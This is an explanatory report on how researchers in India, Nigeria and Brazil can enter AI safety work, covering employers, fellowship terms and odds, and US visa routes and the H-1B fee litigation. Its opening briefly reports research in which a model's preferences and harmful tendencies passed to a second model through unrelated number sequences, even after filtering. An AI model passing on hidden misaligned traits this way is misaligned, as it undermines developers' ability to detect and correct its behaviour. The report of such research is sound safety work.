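# Taking part in AI safety research from outside the Bay Area and London: visas, remote work and brain drain

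## The hubs, and the ways to take part from outside them

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their developers did not intend. Much of this work is technical. In one experiment, research fellows at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a language model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, though the numbers had nothing to do with them. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even when the data was carefully filtered. Other work is closer to policy. The British government's AI Security Institute studies what advanced models can do, tests ways to reduce the risks and works with other governments on rules.

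Most people paid to do AI safety research work in or near San Francisco or London, where most of the field's employers, fellowships and shared offices are. In this report, *hub* means the San Francisco Bay Area or London, although some of the work is also done in Washington and Cambridge. A researcher in India, Africa or Latin America who wants to join the field must get a visa, work remotely or find AI safety work locally.

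### Who employs people

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) sorts the AI safety and security vacancies that 540 organizations posted on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, from March 2023 to March 2026. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google posted 645, nonprofits 440, public bodies 386 and universities 229.

Those four groups cover less than half of the total. Zurek sorted organizations by simple rules, such as counting any with "university" or "college" in its name as academic, and left many small companies out of every group. The order of the groups is also uncertain. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, published by 80,000 Hours in early 2025, reported that nonprofits had been the most common employers for nearly all of the previous two years. It added that 80,000 Hours, as a nonprofit that works closely with other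 nonprofits, may be better at finding their jobs. It is clearer that a few large employers placed many of the postings. Anthropic placed 253 of the company postings, and the AI Security Institute placed 215 of the public-body postings, more than all other public bodies combined.

### How concentrated the work is

The nearest thing to a census of staff by city is a map of the whole field, with headcounts and spending, that MATS Research commissioned in spring 2026. MATS runs a mentored research program in Berkeley and London. The contractor who gathered the data left the results for MATS to publish, but the contractor's own notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), explain why such numbers are imprecise. One person held senior positions at four organizations, a charity for young researchers devoted perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort to AI, and contractors were not counted at all.

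Employers are easier to count than staff. 80,000 Hours lists organizations it recommends working for and tags each by subject and region. In November 2026 the list had 45 employers tagged for AI safety and policy, excluding two entries that pool jobs from many institutions. An employer can have several regional tags, so it can appear in more than one row below.

| Tag | Employers, out of 45 |
|---|---|
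| US West Coast | 22 |
| Remote, Global | 16 |
| US East Coast | 15 |
| UK | 11 |
| Europe outside the UK | 6 |
| Anywhere in Asia, Africa or Latin America | 0 |
| Visa sponsorship | 12 |

Three employers are tagged with both the West Coast and the UK, so 30 of the 45 (two-thirds) have a presence in at least one of the two regions. These regions are larger than the Bay Area and London, and the tagging contains errors. For example, ERA, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, is listed under Europe excluding the UK.

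A count of employers also gives a small think tank the same weight as OpenAI, so it is a poor guide to where the jobs are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had 95 open roles listed in safety, policy and security. All 45 employers had about 250 listed, some of them in other fields. Anthropic and OpenAI are tagged only as West Coast, and DeepMind only as UK.

In an older count of vacancies, made some time before mid-2024, a commenter in the forum thread *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* filtered the 80,000 Hours board by city and found 61 of 112 AI safety and policy roles in San Francisco and 16 in London. The two cities' combined share, 69%, is close to their two-thirds share of employers in 2026, but vacancies and employers are too different for the match to prove that nothing has changed. Both counts put London well behind San Francisco, although Semafor's *Reports*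 (2025) described London as becoming the epicenter of AI safety because of DeepMind's presence there.

These figures cover only organizations that one careers organization knows about and thinks worth recommending, so a small group in Nairobi or Bogotá could do good work for years without appearing. The zero in the table means that none of the 45 employers has a tag for those regions, not that nobody there works on AI safety. The full list does include one organization with an Asia tag, Concordia AI, which advises on safe AI development with a focus on China, but it falls outside the 45 because its subject tag is for relations between China and the West. Robertson, in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*, announced a map of more than 100 AI safety communities that meet in person around the world, so interest in the subject has spread much further than paid work. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri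 (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up government bodies like the AI Security Institute.

### Why people go to the hubs

Supervision seems to be the scarcest resource in the field. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. By their account, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, so organizations short of senior people hire candidates who need almost no supervision. These organizations cannot risk a bad hire, but they learn less than they want from interviews and publications. They therefore rely on having worked with the candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who has. Academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant."

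This puts people far from the hubs at a disadvantage. A strong student in Lagos may have excellent references from people no hiring manager in Berkeley has heard of. The usual remedy is a *fellowship*, a paid, mentored research placement that usually lasts two to six months and often leads to a job in the field. It gives an established researcher time to watch the newcomer work. MATS has an obvious interest in saying that fellowships matter, and its report summarizes impressions without giving numbers. But the report also includes some criticism of programs like its own, including that several organizations found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

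People also move to the hubs to be near colleagues. MATS's *Summer 2025* page calls daily contact with other fellows and the wider field a core part of the program, and strongly encourages people to come in person. Employers often require it. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, a job advertisement, places the role in San Francisco with three days a week in the office, and offers help with relocation. The people MATS interviewed said that nobody outside the companies that make commercial models can study how to build safety measures into one without making it worse at everything else. The companies tend to fill those roles from their own engineering staff.

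Researchers also need money for their own pay and for computing power, since experiments on large models take many hours on expensive chips. The Anthropic Fellows Program provides both, along with mentoring. An unofficial copy of its announcement, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing per fellow.

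According to the same page, over 40% of the first cohort went on to full-time jobs at Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't show how much the program helped, which depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without it. People good enough to win a place might have found a job in the field anyway.

Pay cannot be the whole explanation, though. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute with drawing top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. The institute also tests some of the most advanced models before release, and researchers may accept lower pay for access they can get almost nowhere else.

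Most of these advantages are individually available outside the hubs. A mentor can meet by video call, and cloud companies rent chips to anyone who can pay. Chance conversations are much harder to reproduce, such as one over lunch in which someone mentions an opening before advertising it.

### Four courses open to someone elsewhere

The most obvious course is to move permanently. That takes *work authorization*, the legal right to work in a country through citizenship, residence or a visa that allows it. A foreigner who lacks it usually needs *visa sponsorship*, in which an employer or approved organization vouches for the visa application and takes on legal duties for it. Only 12 of the 45 employers on the 80,000 Hours list have the sponsorship tag, and all 12 are also tagged for the West Coast or the UK. Sponsors are therefore easiest to find in the hubs, where the jobs also are. An employer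 without the tag may still sponsor visas, so it is worth asking before spending a week on an application.

Even with an offer and a sponsor, an applicant still needs a government to approve the visa. The *refusal rate* is the share of decided visa applications that officials turn down, and governments usually report it by nationality or by place of application. Because the rate describes a group, a well-prepared applicant's odds may be better or worse than the group's.

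A second possibility is to go for a few months, normally on a fellowship, and then return or look for a way to stay. This is a smaller commitment, and less is lost if the work turns out to be a poor fit. The legal position can be awkward because a fellowship falls somewhere between study and employment. A *visitor visa* allows a short stay for meetings and conferences but normally not employment, so it suits a three-day workshop, but it is risky to assume it covers a paid placement. Programs also differ in whom they accept from abroad.

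*Remote participation* means doing a fellowship or job from one's own country, without moving to the host's city. Sixteen of the 45 employers carry the "Remote, Global" tag, and ten of those also carry a West Coast or UK tag. At those ten, a remote worker may well have colleagues who see each other every day. MATS prefers fellows to come in person but is open to remote participation, and for its autumn 2026 program it acknowledged that coming may not always be feasible. For a remote job, someone also has to handle the contract, tax and social insurance in the worker's country. Many foreign organizations hand this to an *employer of record*, a company that legally employs the worker there on their behalf.

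The last option is to work for a local organization or start one. In Toronto, for example, Trajectory Labs, a nonprofit operating since January 2025, runs a downtown office for about 30 people working on AI safety and holds events more than once a week. It had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, and a group without such a backer would have to start much smaller.

Local work may also have a different subject. *Latin America in Search of Its Stake in AI Safety* describes a regional debate that is mostly about bias, lost jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign-built models. Concern about human extinction is new there, and some critics think it draws money and attention away from harms that are already happening. A local researcher can treat this as an obstacle or an opportunity, but cannot expect an audience for a Berkeley research agenda brought in unchanged.

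People can easily combine these routes, for example by spending four months in London, then returning home to work remotely from a desk in a local office. This is one reason why someone's departure is not necessarily a lasting loss. *Brain drain* means a lasting loss to a place when its skilled people leave, after counting the people, money, knowledge and training it gets back. Emigration can also produce *brain gain*, a rise in skills in the place people leave, for example because more people train in the hope of leaving. People disagree about whether local AI safety communities are experiencing brain drain or brain gain.

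### Three invented people

Sandhya, Tunde and Lívia are invented, and so is every detail about them. Each has one passport and no claim to another.

| | Sandhya, 31 | Tunde, 28 | Lívia, 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Bengaluru | Lagos | São Paulo |
| Nationality | Indian | Nigerian | Brazilian |
| Degree | Bachelor's in computer science | Master's in computer science; third year of a doctorate at the University of Lagos | Bachelor's in economics from the University of São Paulo, 2025 |
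| Work | Seven years as a machine learning engineer | Part-time teaching | A six-month internship |
| Publications | One workshop paper, as second author | Three peer-reviewed papers, two as first author | None |
| Savings | $35,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |

Sandhya wants an engineering job on a safety team. Her skills are in demand. Zurek found that the AI companies asked for software engineering in 39% of their postings, slightly more often than they asked for research. But she earns about $45,000 a year, helps support her mother in Mysuru, and would have to resign to take a four-month placement that might lead to nothing.

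Tunde studies whether safety training that works in English also works when people write to a model in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin. He has the best publication record of the three and the least money; his savings are less than one week of the Anthropic stipend. His supervisor is supportive but works on computer networks and knows nobody in AI safety. Tunde has never applied for a foreign visa. If he could get a mentor and a computing budget without moving, they would help him more than a move would.

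Lívia hopes to work on AI policy but does not yet know whether she is good at it. She has completed an online course on AI governance and helps run a reading group of a dozen people, two of whom are already applying to programs abroad. There are few openings at her level, since 80,000 Hours found that most postings were for people with between one and nine years of experience. Among the postings Zurek classified, public bodies asked for policy skills in 55% of their postings and AI companies in 14%.

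## Finding a fellowship or job that accepts applicants from abroad

Most AI safety fellowships accept applications from any country, but they vary widely in how much they help a foreigner who wins a place. The rules can differ even within one organization, such as GovAI, a nonprofit that researches how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* comes with a three-month work visa for those who need one, but its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, in Washington, is open only to people who already have the right to work in the US.

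### The main programs

MATS takes about 120 fellows in each round. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, most work in Berkeley and the rest mainly in London. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, has more than 300 visitors a week. Fellows on its *Astra Fellowship* work there for five months, and Constellation also handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship.

In London, LASR Labs puts participants into teams of three or four, and each team writes an academic paper with a supervisor. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which about 25 people share an office and each fellow has an outside mentor. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a similar arrangement in Cambridge for technical and policy research.

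SPAR takes place entirely online. Mentees in SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* work 5 to 20 hours a week, so they can keep a job or continue a degree. They are unpaid, as SPAR's 2025 listing *Mentor* describes it as a volunteer program.

All terms in the table were checked in early December 2026. The terms for Astra, Pivotal and SPAR are from earlier rounds and may change for the next one.

| Program | Place and length | Pay | Who may apply | Visa help | Remote option | Round |
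|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley or London, 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | Anyone 18 or over | J-1 visa for Berkeley, nothing for London | Case by case | Winter 2027 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Berkeley, San Francisco or London, 4 months | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | People with work authorization in the US, UK or Canada | None | Only inside those three countries | January 2027 |
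| Astra (Constellation) | Berkeley, 5 months | $8,400 a month | International applicants welcome | "Support and guidance" | No | January 2026 |
| LASR Labs | London, 13 weeks | £15,000, plus flights and food | No nationality rule | Support with a temporary work visa | No | Winter 2027 |
| Pivotal (Häberli and colleagues) | London, 9 weeks | £6,000 or £8,000, plus travel, meals and £2,000 towards housing | Anyone 18 or over | Advice and some money; fellows get their own visa | No | Summer 2026 |
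| ERA | Cambridge, 10 weeks | £10,000, plus travel and meals | Anyone 18 or over | Yes | No sign of one | Winter 2027 |
| GovAI, London | London, 3 months | £12,000, plus travel and lunch | Applicants from anywhere | Sponsors a 3-month work visa | No, though senior people can ask for changes | Winter 2027 |
| GovAI, Washington | Washington, 3 months | $21,000, plus travel and lunch | People with the right to work in the US | None | No | Winter 2027 |
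| SPAR | Online, 3 months, part-time | None | No nationality rule | Not necessary | Always remote | Spring 2026 |

The British programs pay between about £670 a week (Pivotal's lower rate) and £1,150 (LASR Labs). Anthropic pays £2,310 a week, twice as much as LASR, but only to people who can already work in one of the three countries. ERA covers lodging and visas, so its £10,000 may well be worth more than GovAI's £12,000 in London. Applicants with little money saved may want to ask whether the program buys the flight itself or reimburses them later.

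### Two opposite rules: MATS and Anthropic

MATS, which describes itself as an educational seminar and research program, provides non-Americans with a J-1, a US visa for exchange visitors. MATS sometimes lets a strong candidate take part for 20 hours a week instead of 40, but never on a J-1. A foreigner who needs a part-time place, for example to keep a job, has to take part remotely or from Britain.

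If a fellow has trouble getting a US visa, MATS says it can probably offer a place in its London office, but it gives no visa support for London. This fallback therefore works much better for someone who already has the right to be in Britain than for someone who would have to apply for a second visa alone. MATS planned to send its offers for winter 2027 in early to mid-November, about nine weeks before the January 19 start. A fellow who learns in mid-December that the US has refused the visa would have about a month, including Christmas, to get into Britain.

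Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024) tells fellows to enter Britain as academic visitors and makes those who need a visa solely responsible for getting it. For its summer 2026 round, Pivotal promised decisions by May 22 for a program that began on June 29, which left 38 days to get a visa. Participants at LASR Labs and GovAI instead come on temporary work visas, with the program's support. GovAI warns that fellows will have to spend some time in the country where they apply while officials process the application, so it is unwise to book other travel for those weeks.

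MATS also has a remote option, which depends mainly on the mentor's agreement. Staying home is easier during the funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which fellows can apply for if they have a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. Recently, about 80% of those who applied for an extension got one. They can spend it in a MATS office or, if the mentor agrees, somewhere else. Someone could therefore go to Berkeley for 12 weeks and then do up to a year of paid research at home.

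Anthropic's rule is simpler and stricter. Fellows must already have full-time work authorization in the US, Britain or Canada, or get it without the company's help, and they must be in that country during the program. They can work remotely within that country, but a British citizen who lives in Lagos could not do the fellowship from there. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, The Anthropic Institute (Economics & Policy)*, an advertisement on a board for remote jobs, carries the same restriction for the January 2027 round.

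The phrase about getting authorization without help allows some foreigners to apply, such as recent graduates of American or British universities whose permits aren't tied to one employer, but it doesn't help people who have never lived in the three countries.

For them, MATS may be a better way to reach Anthropic. Its autumn 2026 program had an "Anthropic stream", in which a group of Anthropic researchers shared one application and supervised projects together. According to MATS, fellows in that stream often received further funding and mentoring, and many ended up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Fellows could come on a J-1 visa. Astra is less useful for this because the Anthropic and OpenAI mentors on Constellation's list take part through their own companies' fellowships.

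### The odds of getting in

MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and made offers to about 120 applicants, a little over 5%. It put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

These figures come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses with no named author, hosted on a separate website from the program's own. It is almost certainly internal work by MATS or someone working for it, because it draws on applications, mentors' ratings and alumni surveys that only MATS would hold, and was meant to help design selection for autumn 2026.

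Language models did much of the early sorting, screening the applications for a minimum standard and then scoring those that passed. About 600 people reached the last stage, where the research teams themselves ranked the candidates, and roughly one in five got an offer.

Competition has grown quickly, since the round before had only 1,296 applications. But MATS moved to three rounds a year in 2026, which gives people more chances to reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer applicants, about 26%, said they had applied before. They did better than newcomers, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. They may have learned something from applying before, or the weakest applicants from earlier rounds may have given up.

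Another reason to try again is that the selection is noisy. In three rounds, a commercial coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows. When MATS tried to predict those ratings from everything in the application, it could explain between 8% and 34% of the variation, depending on the round. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, since mentors rate only the people who got in, and those people resemble each other, but a rejection is still weak evidence that someone would have done badly.

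Pivotal usually accepts around 3% of applicants, and Häberli and colleagues put similar programs at 1 to 5%. ERA invites about the top 20% to a first interview. The programs look for similar things, so a few people get several offers and most get none. Five applications with a 4% chance each therefore give less than the 18% or so chance of at least one place that they would if the results were independent. The forms are fairly short. ERA's takes about two hours, and Pivotal's takes under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

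None of the eight organizations appears to publish acceptance rates by country. The MATS analyses cover applicants' gender, race and education, but the published findings have no breakdown by nationality. SPAR comes closest, as Kairos, which runs it, counted 309 mentees in 55 countries in fall 2025. But without the number of applicants from each country, it is impossible to tell whether an applicant from Lagos has the same chance as an equally good one from Boston or a much worse one.

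### What fellows do afterwards

Anthropic's four-month fellowship has the most direct link to a job. The company says it made full-time offers to over 40% of fellows in earlier rounds. But those fellows were all supposed to have work authorization before starting, so the rate is weak evidence of how someone who needs a visa would do.

The other programs report how many alumni stay in the field, regardless of employer. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, and Constellation puts the figure at over 80% for Astra's first group. MATS says about 80% of its alumni work directly in safety or security and about 10% have co-founded safety startups. According to another MATS announcement, the 80% covers only people who finished before 2025, which excludes the larger and more recent rounds.

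*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives these numbers some outside support. It looked up more than 600 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and its preliminary result is that about 80% are still in AI safety. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, which for a foreigner can mean another visa application and another few months without a permanent job.

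Fellows' papers are easier to count than their career outcomes. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracked fellows by round. Excluding the most recent group, which had had only about six months to publish, 203 of 295 fellows had at least one paper after the program. For a researcher who plans to return home, a paper may be more useful than a program's high placement rate, because employers anywhere can read it.

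None of these figures shows what fellows would have done without the fellowship. The 63 people on the MATS waiting list would make a much better comparison than the general public, since they only just missed a place. If most of them also have safety jobs in two years, the fellowship made less difference than the 80% suggests.

There are no published results by country. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, for instance, lists former fellows at the AI Security Institute, RAND and elsewhere, but doesn't say where they came from or whether they needed a visa. An organizer in São Paulo who wants to know how many Brazilian fellows came home would have to ask them one by one.

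### Full-time jobs

Anthropic sponsors visas for full-time staff but not for fellows. It warns that it can't sponsor every role and candidate, but once it has made an offer it promises to make every reasonable effort, and it retains an immigration lawyer. Someone in India without work authorization therefore can't do the four-month fellowship but can apply for a permanent job. The job is harder to get, and many people use a fellowship to prove that they deserve one. Anthropic also expects staff to spend at least 25% of their time in one of its offices, so most of these jobs require a move.

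For other employers, the visa sponsorship tag on the 80,000 Hours list is a good place to start, although it doesn't show which roles qualify. OpenAI offers help with relocation in its advertisement for a safety researcher, but that is not quite a promise to sponsor a visa. GovAI accepts applications for jobs and fellowships from anywhere in the world, but applicants for permanent posts should check that it can help with more than three-month visas. It is useful to ask any employer whether it has recently sponsored someone for the same kind of role, and from which country.

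GovAI also has an entrepreneur-in-residence position for people who want to start an AI governance or safety organization. It comes with a salary for a year and $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. There is no deadline, and GovAI reviews applications as they arrive.

A laboratory with an office in India could hire Indian researchers there without a visa, but it is unclear whether any such office hires for safety research. The 80,000 Hours list has no Asia tag for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but its tags are too rough to settle the question. A company can also open a foreign office for sales or customer support and keep its research elsewhere. The best check is to search the company's careers page by city and see which team each vacancy is on.

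### What remains for Sandhya, Tunde and Lívia

None of the three already has the right to work in the US, Britain or Canada, so they are ineligible for Anthropic's fellowship and GovAI's Washington program. They have also missed the winter 2027 rounds of the other programs, and GovAI's summer 2027 round closed on November 22. SPAR may be the first to reopen. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced more than 130 projects last December, with a deadline of January 14, and the next round could follow a similar schedule.

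Sandhya would not lose money during a fellowship. She earns about $10,400 in twelve weeks, and MATS pays $19,200 plus housing. Astra would pay $42,000 over five months, nearly what she earns in a year. The risk is still that she would have to resign, since she could not keep her job part-time on a J-1.

She could apply to Anthropic directly, since she has the degree and the experience and the company sponsors engineers. She could also do a SPAR project in the evenings, which would give her a mentor in the field who has seen her work. If she resigns, LASR Labs looks like the best fit. It wants people with machine learning engineering experience who hope to join a technical team within a year, and it has taken engineers with a decade at Google. The attraction of MATS is that she might be able to do the extension from Bengaluru, near her mother.

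Tunde's best option is a remote place at MATS. It would give him a mentor and probably money for computing, which was $8,000 a month per fellow in autumn 2026. He may be able to take it part-time alongside his doctorate. MATS reduces the stipend in proportion to the hours, so he would get $9,600 for 12 weeks at 20 hours a week, almost four times his savings. But he would need exceptions to work remotely and to work part-time, and the second is only for exceptionally strong candidates. He should raise both with MATS while applying, since a mentor who dislikes remote supervision can rule out a remote place.

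His papers will help his application, but his references may not. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organization improved an applicant's chances more than any other kind, and his supervisor works on computer networks. A SPAR project would get him such a reference and require only his time. If he wants to go abroad, ERA and LASR Labs suit him better than Pivotal, where he would have to handle his first visa application himself within a few weeks.

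Lívia has the most places to apply to, but her case is the weakest at each. GovAI's London fellowship is closest to what she wants. It has no formal requirements, but GovAI expects the most promising candidates to have graduate study or relevant experience, and she has only a bachelor's degree and one internship. ERA and Pivotal are more realistic because both take policy researchers and Pivotal has accepted first-year undergraduates. The economics and policy track of Anthropic's fellowship seems to suit her well, but she lacks work authorization and would also need to be fluent in Python, a programming language.

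She doesn't yet know whether she is good at policy research, so a SPAR policy project would be a sensible place to start. Mentors there often look for a background in economics, and many mentees have never done research. She would learn more about her ability from three months on a project than from another online course, and she would still have her $5,000.

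## Getting permission to work in the United States

A foreigner who wins a fellowship or job in Berkeley usually has to satisfy three sets of American officials. For most work visas, the employer first petitions US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides whether the person and the job qualify. The worker then applies for the visa at a US consulate, normally in their own country, and a border officer decides whether to let them in. Officials can refuse at any stage, so an approved petition does not guarantee a visa. A researcher whose visa has expired can often go on working in the US legally, but after a trip abroad they usually need a new visa to return, and they could be refused.

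The table lists the main routes in roughly the order researchers encounter them. A green card gives permanent residence. The charges are approximate and exclude lawyers' fees, which are often several thousand dollars for an O-1A or a green card.

| Route | Purpose | Who starts the process | Yearly limit | Length | Government charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-1 | Research exchange or training | An approved exchange sponsor | None | Up to 5 years, depending on category | $400 |
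| F-1 | A degree, then work in the same field | A university | None | The degree plus 1 to 3 years | $535, plus tuition |
| H-1B | A job that requires a degree | The employer | 85,000, with exemptions | 3 years, renewable to 6 | $2,000 to $5,000 |
| O-1A | Work by someone near the top of their field | An employer or agent | None | Up to 3 years, renewable | $1,700, less for nonprofits |
| EB-1A | Green card for someone near the top of their field | The researcher | About 40,000, shared with other groups | Permanent | $1,000 for the petition |
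| National interest waiver | Green card for work of national importance | The researcher | About 40,000, shared with other groups | Permanent | $1,000 for the petition |

### Exchange and student visas

The J-1 is the exchange visa that MATS arranges for its Berkeley fellows. Only an organization with State Department approval can sponsor one. Most research universities have that approval, and a small nonprofit without it can host someone through an outside sponsor, which checks the placement and charges a fee. Once the sponsor has issued its form, the main delay is the wait for a consular interview.

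Each J-1 category has its own conditions. An intern must be a student or have graduated within the past 12 months. A trainee with a degree needs at least a year of related work experience outside the US. Researchers can also come as short-term scholars, for up to six months, or as research scholars, for up to five years. Someone accepted to a fellowship may therefore not qualify for the category its sponsor uses.

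After their exchange ends, some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. This rule applies if the US or the home government paid for the exchange, if the visitor came for medical training, or if the visitor's field is on a State Department list of skills that the home country needs. In December 2024 the department removed India, Brazil and more than 30 other countries from the list, but Nigeria stayed on it. People under the rule can apply for a waiver, and the rule does not block them from getting an O-1A.

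An F-1 visa is for study at an approved American school. The student must show that they can pay for the first year, which is easy with a funded doctorate and hard with most master's degrees. For someone who wants a job, the main attraction is optional practical training, which lets graduates work in their field for one year. Those with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can usually add two more. They can change employers during this time, and the employer does not have to win a lottery. Some foreigners can join Anthropic's fellowship with this work permission.

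Applicants for J-1 and F-1 visas must convince a consular officer that they intend to leave the US afterwards. A young person without a house, a family or a permanent job may find this hard to show. Officers refused about 41% of student visa applications in the fiscal year ending September 2024. A green card petition can make approval less likely, since it is evidence that the applicant wants to stay. Someone who plans to use a J-1 or F-1 first should therefore get legal advice before filing a petition.

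### How the H-1B lottery works

The H-1B is the usual visa for a skilled job that requires a degree in a related subject. *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026) gives the yearly limit as 65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for workers with advanced degrees. The extra 20,000 are only for people with an advanced degree from an American university.

More people want H-1B visas than can have them, so USCIS holds a lottery. Employers register their candidates in March, for $215 each. According to USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4*, an employer can file the full petition only if its registration is selected. The worker can start on October 1 at the earliest. A laboratory that decides in April to hire an engineer in Bengaluru must therefore wait 11 months to register, and the engineer can't start until about 18 months after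 the decision. USCIS turns down only a few percent of full petitions, so the lottery is usually the bigger obstacle.

Every candidate used to have the same chance in the lottery. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) changed that, starting with the March 2026 lottery. The Department of Labor publishes four wage levels for each occupation in each area, and a candidate now gets between one entry (Level I, the lowest) and four (Level IV), depending on the highest level that the offered salary reaches. A senior engineer's offer from a leading AI company would probably reach Level IV, while a new graduate's first job at a startup might only reach Level I.

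According to the law firm Seyfarth, the department projected that this would cut chances by 48% at Level I and raise them by 3% at Level II, 55% at Level III and 107% at Level IV.

Those percentages can be combined with the number of people who entered. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, reports that employers submitted 211,600 registrations in March 2026. USCIS draws from the whole pool for the 65,000 ordinary visas, as Brown Immigration Law's *Final Rule Imposing Weighted Selection Process for H-1B Lottery* describes, and then draws again for the extra 20,000 from the holders of American advanced degrees who are left. A candidate without such a degree is only in the first draw. In an equal lottery their chance would have been 65,000 out of 211,600, or about 31%. Applying the projected changes gives:

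- Level I: 31% × 0.52 = about 16%
- Level IV: 31% × 2.07 = about 64%

These are rough estimates. USCIS normally selects more people than there are visas because some employers never file the petition, which improves everyone's chances. But the calculation assumes the mix of salaries that the department expected. If employers offered more Level III and IV salaries than that, each entry had a lower chance of being selected. The calculation also slightly overstates the gap between the two levels, because a Level IV candidate's other entries no longer count once one is selected.

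The odds may well be worse in March 2027. The 2026 lottery took place while employers still faced a $100,000 payment for most workers hired from abroad, and registrations were 38.5% below the previous year's 343,981. If the payment is not reinstated and registrations return to their earlier level, the same calculation gives odds of about 10% at Level I and 39% at Level IV.

People who studied in the US have several advantages. An American master's degree gives them a second draw, and three years of optional practical training can let them enter three lotteries while they work. At 16% a year, three attempts give about a 41% chance of being selected at least once, not counting the second draw. SHRM reports that 71.5% of those selected in 2026 had American advanced degrees, up from 57% a year earlier. *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026), by the law firm Adams and Reese, advises employers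 to look for foreign graduates already in the country. An engineer with an Indian degree and no American one therefore faces more competition for the same job before the lottery starts.

### Employers and nationalities that avoid the lottery

The H-1B lottery doesn't apply to universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, government research organizations, or nonprofits for which research is a fundamental activity. These employers can file petitions at any time of year, for any number of workers.

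The exemption from the H-1B cap matters a great deal in AI safety, where nonprofits are among the main employers. A nonprofit that publishes technical research has a good argument for the exemption, but one that mainly runs courses or lobbies may not. An applicant can ask whether the organization has obtained a cap-exempt H-1B before. If it hasn't, its lawyer will have to show USCIS what share of its work is research.

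The exemption depends on the employer, so a researcher who moves from a university to Anthropic would normally have to go through the lottery. Researchers can sometimes take a second job at a company if they keep the exempt one, and split the week between the two.

Citizens of a few countries have their own work visas. Mexicans can use the TN, which covers a fixed list of professions and has no yearly limit. Chileans can use the H-1B1, which is limited to 1,400 people a year. Citizens of India, Nigeria and Brazil have no equivalent.

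A company can also transfer someone from a foreign office on an L-1 visa. The worker needs at least a year with the company abroad, in a management job or one that requires special knowledge of the business. Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports that Alphabet, which owns Google, has moved to expand in India after changes to American visa processing. This expansion could eventually help Indian researchers get to California, but only if the Indian office hires them for relevant work.

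### The $100,000 payment

In September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), that required employers to pay $100,000 with a new H-1B petition for a worker outside the US. The restriction took effect on September 21 and was to last 12 months. Trump argued that employers were using the program to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers.

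The payment mainly affected the people this report is about. According to the law firm Littler, USCIS applied it when the worker was abroad, when the employer asked for the visa to be issued at a consulate, or when a worker in the US had broken the terms of their stay. It did not apply to foreign students already in the country who switched to an H-1B, or to people renewing one. Hiring an engineer in Lagos could therefore cost an employer $100,000 more than hiring the same engineer in Boston. Universities and research nonprofits could skip the lottery but were not exempt from the payment. Raymond reports that few employers ever paid it.

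Judges disagreed about whether the president could impose the payment. The law gives presidents broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners, but only Congress can impose a tax. In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld the payment in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby (Fortune, 2025). Howell treated it as a use of the president's power over entry.

In Massachusetts, 20 states brought a separate case before Judge Leo Sorokin, who reached the opposite conclusion on June 8, 2026. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that Sorokin found the payment was a tax Congress had not authorized. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, he also found that the government had skipped the public consultation that new rules require, and he voided the policy nationwide.

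EY's *Stay granted in federal court case vacating $100,000 H-1B payment* reports that Sorokin agreed on June 12 to pause the ruling temporarily, which let USCIS keep demanding the money. On July 24, the federal appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the ruling for the rest of the appeal because the government had not shown it was likely to win. Four days later, USCIS agreed to stop collecting the payment. But AILA's *CA1 Denies Government's Request for Stay* (2026), a notice from the American Immigration Lawyers Association, quotes the agency as still planning to collect if a court lifts the order.

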